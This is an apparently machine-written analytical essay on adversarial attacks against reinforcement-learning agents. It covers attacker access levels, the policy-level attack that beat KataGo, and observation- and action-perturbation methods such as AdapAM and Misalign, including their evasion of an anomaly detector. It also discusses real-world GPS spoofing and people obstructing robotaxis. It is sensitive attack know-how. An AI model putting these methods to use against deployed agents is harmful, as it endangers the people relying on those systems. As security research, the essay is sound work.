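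But a bystander can defeat its victims without revealing a flaw in them. Three cars that spread out across a road can make a fourth late however well it drives, and the adversaries earn reward for causing delay, among other failures. StarCraft units can also block a path. The win rates don't distinguish victims that were misled from victims that were blocked. Hiding the neutral units from the victims, as Gleave and colleagues hid the adversary from the runner, would help to separate the two cases, because units can block a path even when the victims can't see them.

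## What black-box means and how the argument for policy-level attacks runs

Attackers described as black-box don't read the victim's weights, but they differ greatly in what else they know.

### Grades of read access

Research on image classifiers has the same problem. *SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks. In most versions of black-box access, the attacker can send inputs to the model and see its outputs, which may be confidence scores for every class, scores for the top few classes, or a single label. Some attackers can't send any test inputs before the real attack. Attackers also start with different amounts of data. These differences make comparisons between attacks unreliable. In one case that Suya and colleagues examined, an older attack outperformed its supposed successor once both could use the same resources.

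An agent in a shared environment has more to observe than a classifier does. Andam and colleagues distinguish attackers who know the weights, those who have records of observations and actions, those who have observations only, and those who have nothing. Adding network queries and actions seen in play gives six grades:

- The attacker can read the weights, and so can compute everything that the network computes.
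- The attacker can feed the network any observation and read the output, but can't read the weights.
- The attacker has observation-action pairs, which are records of what the victim observed and what it then did.
- The attacker sees the victim's actions in play, but not the observations behind them.
- The attacker sees the victim's observations, but not its actions.
- The attacker sees nothing of the victim.

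An attacker can learn more from queries than from records, which cover only the situations that came up. For example, an attacker who can query one of the two robots at the doors can find out how it would react to a blocked left door from any distance, without moving anything.

The list isn't a strict ranking, because seeing only actions is neither better nor worse than seeing only observations. Somebody standing in the warehouse sees where the robots drive but not their sensor readings, while somebody who has tapped the sensor feed has the readings but may never see the robots. "Nothing" is a slight exaggeration, because Andam and colleagues' most restricted attacker still knows how many agents there are, how many numbers each observation contains and the range of those numbers.

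### What the label leaves out

Training an attack can also require a reward, a view of the whole game, a simulator and a very large number of practice episodes. Papers often ignore these requirements when they call an attack black-box. Andam and colleagues compare eight earlier attacks on multi-agent systems. In all eight, the attacker knows the agents' observations, actions and rewards, yet three count as black-box.

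For example, the attacker in Li and colleagues' Adversarial Minority Influence (AMI) doesn't know the victims' weights or rewards, but during training it needs the global state and a way to measure the harm it does.

The attacker also needs a simulator in which the victims behave as they do in reality. Li and colleagues had trained the victims themselves, so they could run the victims' own policies in their simulator. An outsider would need a copy of those policies, a good imitation of them, or a lot of time with the real robots.

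Chen and colleagues call the setting of their observation-level attack, AdapAM, "strict black-box". At each step, AdapAM chooses which agent to perturb and which harmful action to aim for, then computes the perturbation on a surrogate policy. The attacker never reads the victims' weights, but it collects their observations and actions, and the part that chooses the targets takes in the global state and learns from the team's reward. During training, the attacker may also take full control of an agent's actions, which Chen and colleagues compare to a driver taking over from an autonomous car. This fits poorly with their objection that attackers rarely have such control, unless control is much easier to get before an attack than during it.

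Even labels that sound stricter than "black-box" can understate the access an attack needs. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) discusses an earlier method that works under "black-box or no-box access" but still requires the victim to take part in training.

Policy-level attackers can have far more read access than usual. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries in a simulated football game where each agent controls a team of eleven. Some of the adversaries could see the victim network's activations at every step. These adversaries affected the victim only by playing against it, so this was a policy-level attack with white-box access. The best of them did as well after 5 million training steps as an adversary without such access did after 50 million.

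The table compares the main attacks. The second column lists what the attacker reads during the attack, and the last column lists what the attacker needs beforehand.

| Attack | Read access | Write access | Training needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | One agent's weights and observations | That agent's observations | Practice games with control of that agent, its action values, the team's reward |
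| Chen and colleagues, AdapAM | Global state, the agents' observations | One agent's observations at each step | Observation-action pairs, the team's reward, the environment |
| Andam and colleagues, with reading | The agents' observations | The agents' observations | Recorded observations, usually from 5,000 steps |
| Andam and colleagues, without reading | Only the format of the observations | The agents' observations | None |
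| Lee and colleagues, Wolfpack | Global state, all actions, the team's value functions | Actions of one agent, then of several others | Records of play |
| Lee and colleagues, interaction-breaking | Global state, all actions | Observations and actions | Records of all observations and actions |
| Gleave and colleagues | The game as the adversary sees it | The attacker's own player | 20 million steps against the victim |
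| Li and colleagues, AMI | One team member's observations | That member's behaviour | A simulator, global state, all actions, a reward |
| Ma and colleagues, SUB-PLAY | Part of the environment, the number of victims | The attacker's own team | Play against the victims, a reward |
| Casper and colleagues | The victim's activations and other network outputs | The attacker's own team | 50 million steps against the victim |
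| *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* | The victim network's output for any input | The attacker's own moves | About a million games against the victim |

### The attack on KataGo

The last attack in the table is hard to classify as either white-box or black-box. Its victim was KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and they capture a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The game ends when both players pass.

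KataGo's network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before moving, the program normally uses the network to search through continuations. Each "visit" adds one position to the search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* estimates that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and becomes better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits per move.

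The researchers could feed any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but did not use its weights. They call this gray-box access. During games, their adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

A program that learns by self-play predicts its opponent's replies with its own network. The adversary instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, and searched for moves that would win against them. This prediction is accurate when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates KataGo's strength when it searches. Another version of the attack simulated KataGo's full search at each of its turns, which multiplied the computation by the number of visits in that search.

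The adversary's network started with random weights, so at first it would have lost almost every game to full-strength KataGo. The researchers therefore began by training it against earlier, weaker versions that KataGo's developers had published. Whenever the adversary won more than half of its games, they moved it on to a stronger version.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against the latest KataGo playing without search. Its training took about 20 V100 GPU-days, or 0.13 per cent of the computing time used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The adversary secured one corner and left scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. Under the computer rules used in KataGo's training, that area did not count as KataGo's while those stones remained. KataGo passed, then the adversary passed and won on points. In a sample of 250 games,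 KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent after its final move, but KataGo won only three.

The researchers then hard-coded a defence that let KataGo pass only when every legal move it had left was inside completely safe territory. With this rule, KataGo won all 1,000 games against the first adversary and was almost as strong as before in normal play. But the rule also usually stopped KataGo from passing in seki, which are standoffs where passing is the right move because whichever player moves first loses stones. Another adversary, trained from the weights of an early KataGo version, learned to set up these standoffs.

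Repeating the original attack on the defended program produced the "cyclic-adversary". It lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often recognises the danger only one move before the capture. The cyclic-adversary's results were these:

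| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended | No search | 1,048 | 100 |
| Defended | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7 |
| Undefended | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3 |
| Undefended | 1 million | 50 | 82 |
| Undefended | 10 million | 50 | 72 |

With 10 million visits, KataGo would need more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so extra search is not a practical defence. The attack took 2,223 processor days to train, which is much more compute than the first attack needed and about 14 per cent of what KataGo's own training used. However, a version trained for roughly half as long won 94 per cent of games against the defended program at 4,096 visits.

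Human amateurs beat both adversaries, so neither adversary beat KataGo by being a better Go player overall. Gleave had called it an open question whether adversarial policies would work against a very strong program, and these results show that they can.

### Which parts of the attack were black-box

The adversary that attacked KataGo queried KataGo's network during training and in every game. Lin and colleagues would call this black-box access, but neither stage was black-box under a definition that excludes queries. The researchers suggest that the adversary could instead learn to predict KataGo from its moves alone. The imitators in *Imitating Opponent to Win* needed tens of millions of steps to copy simulated robots, and the researchers expect Go to require even more.

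They also tested the cyclic-adversary, without further training, on two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The adversary had no access to their networks and kept predicting the replies KataGo would have made. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs.

People who learned the strategy did far better. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and carried out the attack without a computer's help. The expert won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the online server KGS, a version of KataGo run by other people. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero even when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the strategy against both programs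 and against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

These players needed neither the victim's weights nor its network outputs, so their attacks were black-box. But an adversary with greater access had discovered the strategy, over about a million training games in which it could query KataGo.

### The argument in four premises

The case for policy-level attacks rests largely on what attackers can do in practice. Gleave and colleagues point out that pedestrians and other drivers can influence a self-driving car's camera image only through physically possible actions. They can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. Similarly, a trader can send orders to an exchange, where a rival's program will see them, but can't change what the program sees of other people's orders. Li and colleagues argue that attackers would find it prohibitively hard to obtain a vehicle's weights, or to alter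 its camera image pixel by pixel at every step. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Attackers can rarely see inside a deployed model.
2. Attackers who perturb a victim's observations need that inside knowledge to do serious damage.
3. It is easier to get an agent into the victims' environment than to gain control of the victims' inputs or outputs.
4. Interaction with the victims is enough to train a damaging policy.

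If all four premises are true, a policy-level attack is the realistic choice for an attacker with black-box access. But premises 1 and 2 are about read access, while premise 3 is about write access, and an attacker can have either, both or neither. Lin and colleagues' attacker has the weights and alters observations. Casper and colleagues' attacker also sees inside the network, but controls only its own players. Andam and colleagues' attackers alter observations without seeing inside the network, and Gleave and colleagues' attacker has neither kind of access. Whether an attack is black-box therefore doesn't determine its level.

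Chen and colleagues share premise 1 with Li and colleagues, that attackers can't see inside deployed models, but disagree with them on premise 3. They consider control of an agent harder to get, so they conclude that a realistic attacker will perturb observations instead, for example by sticking a patch on an agent's camera.

KataGo is the opposite case, because its weights are public and anyone can calculate which changes to a board position would most disrupt its play. But a person who plays a KataGo bot on a server can change the position it receives only by making legal moves. That person is therefore limited to a policy-level attack, even with full knowledge of the network.

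Another group found that adding two moves to the board could make KataGo play badly when it used fewer than 50 visits. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* objects that an attacker who could force KataGo to make a particular move would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

Premise 2 also leaves out action-level attacks. An attacker who can overwrite an agent's actions may not need to know anything about its network, since even random actions can make a team lose. Only premise 3 gives a reason to think such an attack is unrealistic.

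### How often attackers can see inside a model

Premise 1 is plausible for a private system that a company runs on its own computers. Li et al. and Andam et al. both treat access to the weights as impractical, but they rely on general plausibility rather than data about real break-ins.

The clearest exceptions are open-weight models, which anyone can download, such as KataGo and the victims in Gleave and colleagues' robot games. In both experiments, the researchers chose to use less access than they could have had, which a real attacker would have no reason to do.

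Casper and colleagues add that some open-source licences require developers who build on the licensed code to publish their own code. Even so, they expect white-box methods to help defenders more than attackers, because developers can always look inside their own models and attackers usually can't.

A leak or theft would give an attacker the same access as an open release. We don't know how often the policies that control robots or vehicles are leaked or stolen, so this possibility is a reason for caution about premise 1 but not evidence against it.

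Products that customers take home are harder to assess. The manufacturer in Ma and colleagues' example installs the same frozen policy in every drone it sells, so every buyer physically has the weights. Whether the buyer can read them depends on how well the manufacturer has protected them. Suya and colleagues describe hardware that keeps a model encrypted but lets its owner query it without limit. Premise 1 is then strictly true, but the attacker has the same gray-box access that was enough to beat KataGo.

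Secrecy also protects a model less if a similar one is public. The KataGo results suggest that an attacker could develop an attack on an open program and then use it on a closed one with the same weakness, without ever seeing inside the closed one.

Premises 1 and 4 are also in tension. Training an adversarial policy takes a lot of practice, and the easiest way to get it is to run a copy of the victim in a simulator. But an attacker with a copy can probably query its network, and may be able to read its weights. Without a copy, the attacker has to practise against the deployed system, which is slower and may be expensive. If the developers offer the system only through an interface they control, they can also limit how many episodes anyone gets, as Casper and colleagues point out.

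## Whether perturbation attacks need the victim's internals

The second premise is that attackers must know a victim's internals to do serious damage by perturbing its observations. The best argument for it is that there are far too many possible perturbations to find a harmful one by chance. The Stalker in Lin and colleagues' experiment observes 96 numbers. An attacker who moves each one up or down by ε has 2⁹⁶ combinations to choose from and, without the victim's gradient, no obvious way to tell which are harmful.

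A rough calculation shows how much the gradient helps an attacker. Suppose that J, the measure of harm, changes almost linearly over such a small range, and that changing any of the numbers by one unit changes J by g. An attacker who knows the gradient can move every number by ε in the harmful direction, which raises J by 96εg. If the attacker picks the directions at random, most of the effects cancel out, so J typically changes by √96 · εg, or about 10εg, and is as likely to fall as to rise.

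This is a good argument only against random guessing, because researchers have found several other ways to choose a perturbation without the victim's weights.

### Computing the gradient on another network

An attacker who has the victim's training environment, such as a copy of the game, can train a surrogate policy there and use it to compute perturbations. Huang and colleagues tested this on their Atari agents. The perturbations worked best on the network they were computed for, less well on one trained by the same algorithm from different starting weights, and least well on one trained by a different algorithm. Even across algorithms, they lowered the score significantly in most games. When the attacker changed a few pixels by a lot instead of every pixel by a little, perturbations computed on the surrogate worked nearly as well as those computed on the victim's own network. More recently,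 *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) suggests training an agent with DQN, an older algorithm, as a substitute for a victim trained with PPO.

An attacker without access to the environment can train a surrogate to imitate the victim. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) copies the values that the victim's network gives to every action, which requires gray-box access. *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019) starts from 1,000 to 5,000 recorded demonstrations.

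*Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) tests how little an eavesdropper needs to observe to attack an agent. The attacker can't play the game but can record some of the signals that pass between the game and the agent. It trains a network on these recordings, uses that network to compute perturbations and adds them to the frames that the agent receives. The victims were agents playing four Atari games. They had been trained with random noise so that noise alone would do them little harm.

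| What the attacker records | What its network learns to predict | Damage, compared with a surrogate trained in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Frames and actions | The agent's next action | About the same |
| Frames and rewards | The total future reward | Usually needs a larger perturbation |
| Frames only | The next frame | Usually less, but about the same in Breakout |

The third attacker doesn't know the agent's goal or available actions. Its network must still track the ball and the paddle to predict where they will go, and the agent relies on the same features. In Breakout nothing moves unpredictably, so the next frame reveals the agent's action almost exactly. Inkawhich and colleagues also found that perturbations refined over several steps worked no better than single-step ones, probably because the extra steps fitted them too closely to the attacker's own network.

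Transfer is less reliable than these results suggest. In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017), more than 70 per cent of perturbations also affected a second network, but both networks had learned from the same recorded games. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) compared several policies for each simulated robot. More than 78 per cent of the states that were adversarial for one policy of a four-legged robot were also adversarial for each of that robot's other policies. For a two-legged robot, few of the states that were adversarial for one policy were adversarial for any other. An attacker with a single surrogate can't know in advance how well its perturbations will transfer to the victim.

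### Learning from the victim's reward

The attacker can also do without gradients through the victim's network, real or copied, and learn by trial and error which perturbations cost the victim reward. Zhang and Chen's perturbing network works this way. Against a fixed victim, the probability of the next state s′, given the true state s and the false observation õ, is

P(s′ | s, õ) = Σ π(a | õ) · T(s′ | s, a)

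where the sum runs over the victim's actions. This is almost the same reduction that Gleave and colleagues use for adversarial policies, except that the attacker chooses the observation that the victim's policy receives instead of another agent's action.

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) generalises this to attackers who alter states, observations, actions, rewards or any combination of them. It proves that an attacker who knows neither the environment's rules nor the victim's policy can still learn a near-optimal attack, provided the attacker sees the state, observation, action and reward at each step. The amount of practice required grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but that size includes the number of possible observations, which is enormous for camera images, so the guarantee is less useful to an attacker there.

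Zhang and Chen's results for four simulated robots show that the approach can work well when observations are short. The table gives the average reward per episode for agents without special defences, with ε between 0.05 and 0.15.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Inkawhich and colleagues' attack | Best attack using gradients | Learned from reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 2,234 | 794 | 636 |
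| Walker | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,786 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 3,668 | 268 | −872 |
| Half-cheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,637 | 489 | −660 |

The learned attack, which never used the victim's gradients, did the most damage to all four robots. It made the last two run backwards, while the strongest gradient attack made them almost stop. With a gradient, an attacker can work out how to change the victim's next action, but with the reward it can also learn which changes are worth making. The eavesdropping attack was much less effective on the robots than on Atari, and on the Hopper it was slightly weaker than random noise.

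However, the learned attack received extensive training. Zhang and Chen trained a separate perturbing network for each of many settings and report the best result. An attacker could hardly try all those settings without a private copy of the victim. The method also did badly on Atari images and on teams of agents, where the perturbing network must output too many values.

### AdapAM

AdapAM (Chen et al., AAAI 2026) combines the two approaches in an attack on teams. It learns from reward which wrong action to cause, then uses a surrogate to cause it.

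At each step, a selection policy looks at the global state and picks one agent, then picks a harmful action ã for that agent. It earns the negative of the team's reward. Making the two choices one after the other keeps the number of options manageable. The attacker has also trained a surrogate for every agent by adversarial imitation, in which a second network tries to tell the surrogate's behaviour from the real agent's. To find the perturbed observation õ, it minimises

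‖o − õ‖ + max( Z(a′ | õ) − Z(ã | õ), 0 )

Z is the score that the surrogate gives to an action, and a′ is the highest-scoring action other than ã. Suppose the attacker wants one of the two robots at the doors to go right, and the surrogate scores left at 2.0 and right at 1.5. The second term is then 0.5. It falls to 0 once right scores as high as left, and after that only the size of the perturbation matters. This keeps perturbations small, but if the surrogate is slightly wrong, the real robot may still go left.

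Chen and colleagues compared AdapAM with several other attacks on QMIX teams. The table shows the percentage of games the teams won when each attack ran at every step. Lin and colleagues' attack uses one agent's real weights, and Adversarial Minority Influence (AMI) fully controls one agent.

| Task | No attack | AdapAM | Lin and colleagues | AMI | Random noise on every agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
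| StarCraft, 9 mixed units | 100 | 0 | 25 | 17 | 0 |
| StarCraft, 8 Marines | 100 | 0 | 32 | 25 | 6 |
| StarCraft, 24 Zerglings and Banelings | 100 | 22 | 43 | 36 | 16 |
| StarCraft, 27 Marines | 94 | 28 | 47 | 39 | 23 |
| Football, three against one | 100 | 0 | 21 | 16 | 0 |
| Football, counterattack | 100 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

AdapAM beat Lin and colleagues' attack, which could read the victim's weights. This probably has more to do with the choice of target than with the surrogates, because only AdapAM can switch to another agent at every step. The comparison doesn't include a version of AdapAM with the real weights, so how much relying on imitation weakens the attack is unknown. AdapAM worked nearly as well on teams trained to resist attacks, and those teams won none of their games in the four smaller tasks.

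Random noise on every agent, shown in the last column, requires no knowledge of the victims, yet it did about as much damage as AdapAM and more in the two largest battles. This counts against both the premise and AdapAM. But the noise was much cruder. In the StarCraft tasks, its largest change to any number was between 0.33 and 0.39, compared with between 0.12 and 0.19 for AdapAM. A detector that looks for abnormal actions also caught the noise far more reliably, scoring 0.91 against the noise and 0.36 against AdapAM in the battle with 27 Marines, where 1 is perfect detection.

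AdapAM needs the global state and the team's reward rather than the weights. Its threat model also lets the attacker control agents' actions during training, although the published training procedure uses perturbations instead. These results show that an attacker does not need the weights, provided it can practise extensively with the team.

### Working from recordings

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* presents an attack that does not require practising with the victim. The victims are single robots trained to do a task without exceeding a safety limit. The attacker has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and an environment with the same task and rewards where its own agent can practise.

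From these it builds three models. The first is a surrogate policy π̂. The second, f, predicts the next observation from the present one and an action. The third, ĉ, gives a high score to situations that the attacker's own agent got into and the safe demonstrator did not, which serves as a guess at what is dangerous. The attacker then looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

ĉ( f(o, π̂(o + δ)) )

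The attack estimates which action the surrogate would take given the false observation, where that action would lead from the true observation, and how unsafe the result would be. All the gradients come from the attacker's own models.

The attack beat random noise in 12 of 15 simulated tests. In a task where a car drives in circles between two boundaries, it raised the average number of unsafe steps per episode from about 1 to 125 out of 300. In 7 of the tests it also beat attacks that used the victim's own critics. The attack was typically just as strong when it used recordings of a different policy for the same task instead of recordings of the victim, although it failed completely in one case.

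A test on a small wheeled robot directly measured how much access to the victim's weights helps an attacker. The robot drove 300-step stretches of an indoor track. The test recorded the percentage of steps in which the robot either broke a speed or turning limit or was no longer driving because it had left the track. The older attack objective is to change the robot's action as much as possible.

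| Objective | Source of the gradient | Runs that left the track | Average cost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted danger | Surrogate | 17 of 19 | 65.2 |
| Predicted danger | Victim's weights | 5 of 5 | 81.9 |
| Largest change in action | Surrogate | 4 of 10 | 34.7 |
| Largest change in action | Victim's weights | 5 of 5 | 83.9 |
| None (random noise) | None | 0 of 5 | 8.0 |

Random noise had no effect, as expected from the argument that perturbation attacks need the victim's internals. Without the victim's weights, the older attack lost more than half its effect. The new one lost much less, but with so few runs that difference could be due to chance. A good definition of harm seems to make up for much of the missing access. However, the attack required write access deep in the robot's software, because it altered observations after the camera image had been processed.

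### Making teammates disagree

The surrogate attacks on teams require knowledge of the agents' actions, while Andam and colleagues' Misalign attack uses only their observations. Teammates' learned conventions stop working when their observations become inconsistent with one another, regardless of their networks' internals.

The attacker first records the agents' observations for 5,000 steps, without any actions or rewards, and trains an "alignment network" f_θ on the relation between them. In outline, f_θ estimates from one agent's observation what its teammates are observing, and the attacker looks for perturbations that make these estimates as wrong as possible:

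J(õ) = Σ ‖ f_θ(õᵢ) − õ₋ᵢ ‖²

Here õᵢ is what agent i receives, õ₋ᵢ is what its teammates receive, and the sum runs over the agents. The attacker can still use projected gradient descent, because the gradient now comes from a network it trained itself. This answers the argument for the premise, since the attacker has a signal to follow. That signal measures disagreement between agents instead of harm to any one of them.

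The November 2026 version of the paper tests Misalign on 22 tasks: ten in a foraging game, six in a simulated robot warehouse and six in StarCraft, with teams of 3 to 27 agents. Andam and colleagues compare Misalign with a white-box attack, an attack through imitated surrogates, and several kinds of random noise. One kind of noise moves every number by exactly ε in a random direction, which is the largest change the budget allows.

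In StarCraft, Misalign did more damage than the imitation attack at many budgets on five of the six maps, and came close to the white-box attack on two of them. In the warehouse, it did about as well as the imitation attack in all but one task. It worked against teams trained with MAPPO and with QMIX, and 1,000 recorded steps were often enough.

The attack is weaker when agents observe different parts of the environment, because one agent's observation then reveals little about another's. It also remained strong only when the attacker perturbed at least half of the agents. In the foraging game, a budget of 0.2 also made episodes between 2 and 139 per cent longer, depending on the task, but with a budget of 0.15, the teams in two tasks finished slightly sooner than they did without an attack.

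### Perturbing without reading anything

The second attack in the paper doesn't use recordings. Its attacker knows only how many agents there are and the format of their observations. It takes its perturbations from a Hadamard matrix, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows are orthogonal, meaning that the products of their matching entries add up to 0. Two rows of the 4 by 4 matrix are

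(1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1)

and the products add up to 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. Each agent gets a different row, multiplied by ε. Suppose the two robots each observe the same four numbers and ε is 0.05. The attack raises the first number for both robots and lowers the fourth for both, so they still agree on those. It moves the second and third numbers in opposite directions, so the robots' readings of each now differ by 0.1. Exactly opposite perturbations would make two robots disagree more, but three robots can't all receive the opposite of one another's perturbation. Orthogonal rows guarantee some disagreement between every pair.

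The Hadamard attack consistently beat random noise in the warehouse, and often matched the imitation attack there and in the foraging game. When the agents' observations overlapped little, it did at least as well as Misalign. On three of the six StarCraft maps it was hardly better than noise, possibly because long random perturbations are nearly orthogonal anyway, so the Hadamard matrix adds little when an observation contains a hundred numbers or more. This can't be the whole explanation, because some of the warehouse observations are just as long and the attack still beat noise there.

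A blind attacker also can't tell which agents matter. For cases where the attacker can reach only part of the team, Andam and colleagues tried using Misalign's alignment network to choose the targets. This increased the average loss of return by 11.5 percentage points in the foraging game and by about 6 points in the other two benchmarks. In one foraging task the increase was almost 58 points. Even a little read access, in this case only to recorded observations, can therefore help the attacker a lot.

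### Attacks on actions

The premise is about perturbed observations, but an action-level attacker has even less use for the victim's weights. The weights help predict how a false observation will change the victim's action, and an attacker who replaces the action directly doesn't need that prediction. The proof by McMahan and colleagues also covers action-level attacks, and Hu and Zhang's attack policy used the team's reward to learn when and how to interfere.

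Steering a victim to a particular place is harder. *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) trains a policy that adds small changes to a simulated robot's motor commands to drive it to a destination the attacker chooses. The robot's observations remain accurate, so it keeps correcting its course. After training for 5 million steps on a working copy of the robot's policy, the attacker brought a simple robot to the chosen destination about 11 times per 1,000-step episode, while the robot reached its own destination less than once. A car-like robot reached each destination about 5 times.

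The attacker in these results saw only the motor commands and the distance to its chosen destination. When Lee and colleagues also gave it the robot's observations, it did worse, probably because it had more inputs to learn from in the same number of steps.

### How much of the premise survives

The premise that perturbation attacks need the victim's internals is false as stated. Learned perturbations, AdapAM, the attack from recordings and Misalign all did serious damage without the victim's weights, and each beat or came close to at least one attack that used a victim's internals. AdapAM and Misalign worked against teams of agents, so the premise is false for multi-agent systems too.

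Perturbation attacks don't need the victim's internals, but knowing them makes an attack easier. An attacker with the weights can compute a perturbation immediately, while one without them needs recordings, a similar environment or many practice episodes. On the wheeled robot, having the weights more than doubled the damage from the older attack.

Attackers who know less about the victim also seem to need to change more. Lin and colleagues used one Stalker's weights to make its team lose every game by perturbing that Stalker alone. Misalign had to attack at least half of a team to remain strong, and random noise matched AdapAM only with larger changes to every agent's observations. The comparison is rough because the maps and budgets differ, but the pattern makes sense, since an attacker who can't tell which change matters has to make many.

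Keeping the weights secret therefore doesn't protect a team whose sensor readings an attacker can alter. An attacker who falsified the readings of both robots at the doors might well keep them apart without knowing anything about their networks. Such attacks are unrealistic only if attackers can't access the readings.

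## Whether joining the environment is easier than tampering with an agent

The third premise is that adding an agent to the victims' environment is easier than taking control of the victims' inputs or outputs. The case for policy-level attacks now depends largely on this premise, because attackers who can alter a victim's observations don't need its weights. Researchers disagree about whether the premise is true.

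Gleave and colleagues think joining the environment is easier than tampering with an agent, as do Li and colleagues. Besides road traffic, Li and colleagues cite a computing cluster that shares out work among independent machines, where an attacker can legitimately sign up as a worker. Chen and colleagues, who developed AdapAM, think tampering is easier, and call permission to control a target agent's actions "a rare case in practice".

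Each side compares an easy version of its own attack with a hard version of the other side's. Li and colleagues compare driving one's own car with altering a camera image pixel by pixel at every step. Chen and colleagues compare putting a sticker on a camera with taking over a member of the victims' team. Comparing the car with the sticker would be fairer, and it isn't obvious which of those is easier.

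Both papers also test an attack that is harder to carry out than their own example. Adversarial Minority Influence (AMI) controls a member of the victims' team, whereas a driver has no such tie to the surrounding cars. AdapAM can switch to another agent at every step, and doing this with stickers would require one on every camera and a way to keep changing the picture.

### Opponents, bystanders and teammates

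An attacker can often become a victim's opponent or a bystander without the victim's permission. Becoming a teammate is usually harder, because the members of a cooperative team normally train together and belong to one owner, who decides which machines are in it. Peng and colleagues studied bystanders partly because attackers can't always take part in the victims' task.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may have to hijack an agent to join the team, and one of the works they cite for this is about hijacking drones with false signals. An attacker using this method has to tamper with a drone's sensors before running an adversarial policy on it, so joining the team requires the access that the premise treats as harder to get.

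After breaking into a machine, an attacker can often also alter its sensor readings and motor commands, and so can choose among all three levels of attack. Running a hostile policy on the machine may not be the best choice. The detector of abnormal actions that Chen and colleagues tested caught AMI more reliably than AdapAM in all eight tasks, scoring between 0.65 and 0.81 against AMI and between 0.36 and 0.71 against AdapAM, where 1 is perfect detection. AMI is probably easier to detect because it makes the same agent misbehave all the time.

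The detector checked only actions, so a system that also checked sensor readings might catch AdapAM more often. The result also doesn't apply to opponents and bystanders, because a team has much less reason to expect particular behavior from strangers than from its own members, whose usual behavior it can learn.

### False signals from a distance

Andam and colleagues' comparison with false GPS signals also covers lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser light. False GPS signals are common. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* cites an estimate that they affected 41,000 flights in one month. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026), a post by a foundation that promotes more resilient navigation, describes a Georgia Tech study of GPS spoofing at sea.

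Outsiders can therefore alter the readings of at least one kind of sensor without bringing an agent near the victim, which is a counterexample to the premise. But GPS supplies only a position and the time, whereas laboratory attacks usually change most of the numbers in an observation. EconoTimes also links the growth in interference to competition between militaries, so the figures are a poor guide to what a private attacker could do.

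Victims often notice interference, especially jamming, which drowns out the real signal instead of replacing it with a false one. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) describes a Finnair flight to Kuopio, Finland, that had to climb again when interference disrupted its approach, then landed on time from a different direction. An analyst suspected that the jamming over Stockholm that month came from a ship in the Baltic with its tracker switched off. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) reports that the crews of seven ships approaching Long Beach got on their radios on the night of January 29, 2026.

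Spoofing can be harder to notice, because the receiver still shows a position. RNTF's post opens with the grounding of the MSC Antonia off Jeddah in May 2025. These ships and aircraft had crews who could fall back on other instruments, and none was part of a team of learned agents. The incidents are evidence about access to sensors, but not about how much damage a perturbation would do to such a team.

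### Road traffic

Anyone can get close to a self-driving car, on foot or in a car of their own. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, reports that in the autumn of 2026 a man in Denver repeatedly stopped Waymo's driverless taxis by pulling his Toyota in front of them, then boxed them in with traffic cones and threw eggs. The taxis' software treats cones as marking a closed area. Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, reports about 30 incidents since September.

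People noticed, but that didn't stop him. The police had a description of the man and knew which company his car was registered to. The district attorney's office didn't believe a crime had taken place, because there was no damage, but it was still looking for a legal way to end his behaviour. A driver who merely braked at awkward moments would be much less conspicuous.

This case supports the premise, since joining took little effort and was hard to prevent. It is not evidence that attackers will train adversarial policies, because the man apparently needed to know only how the taxis react to obstacles, and anyone who just wants to stop a taxi can do so without machine learning.

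Cones also show that joining and tampering can require the same equipment and nearly the same access. Tangermann adds that some protesters have stopped Waymo cars by blocking their cameras with cones. This interferes with the car's input, whereas a cone standing in the road is part of the environment and the car observes it correctly.

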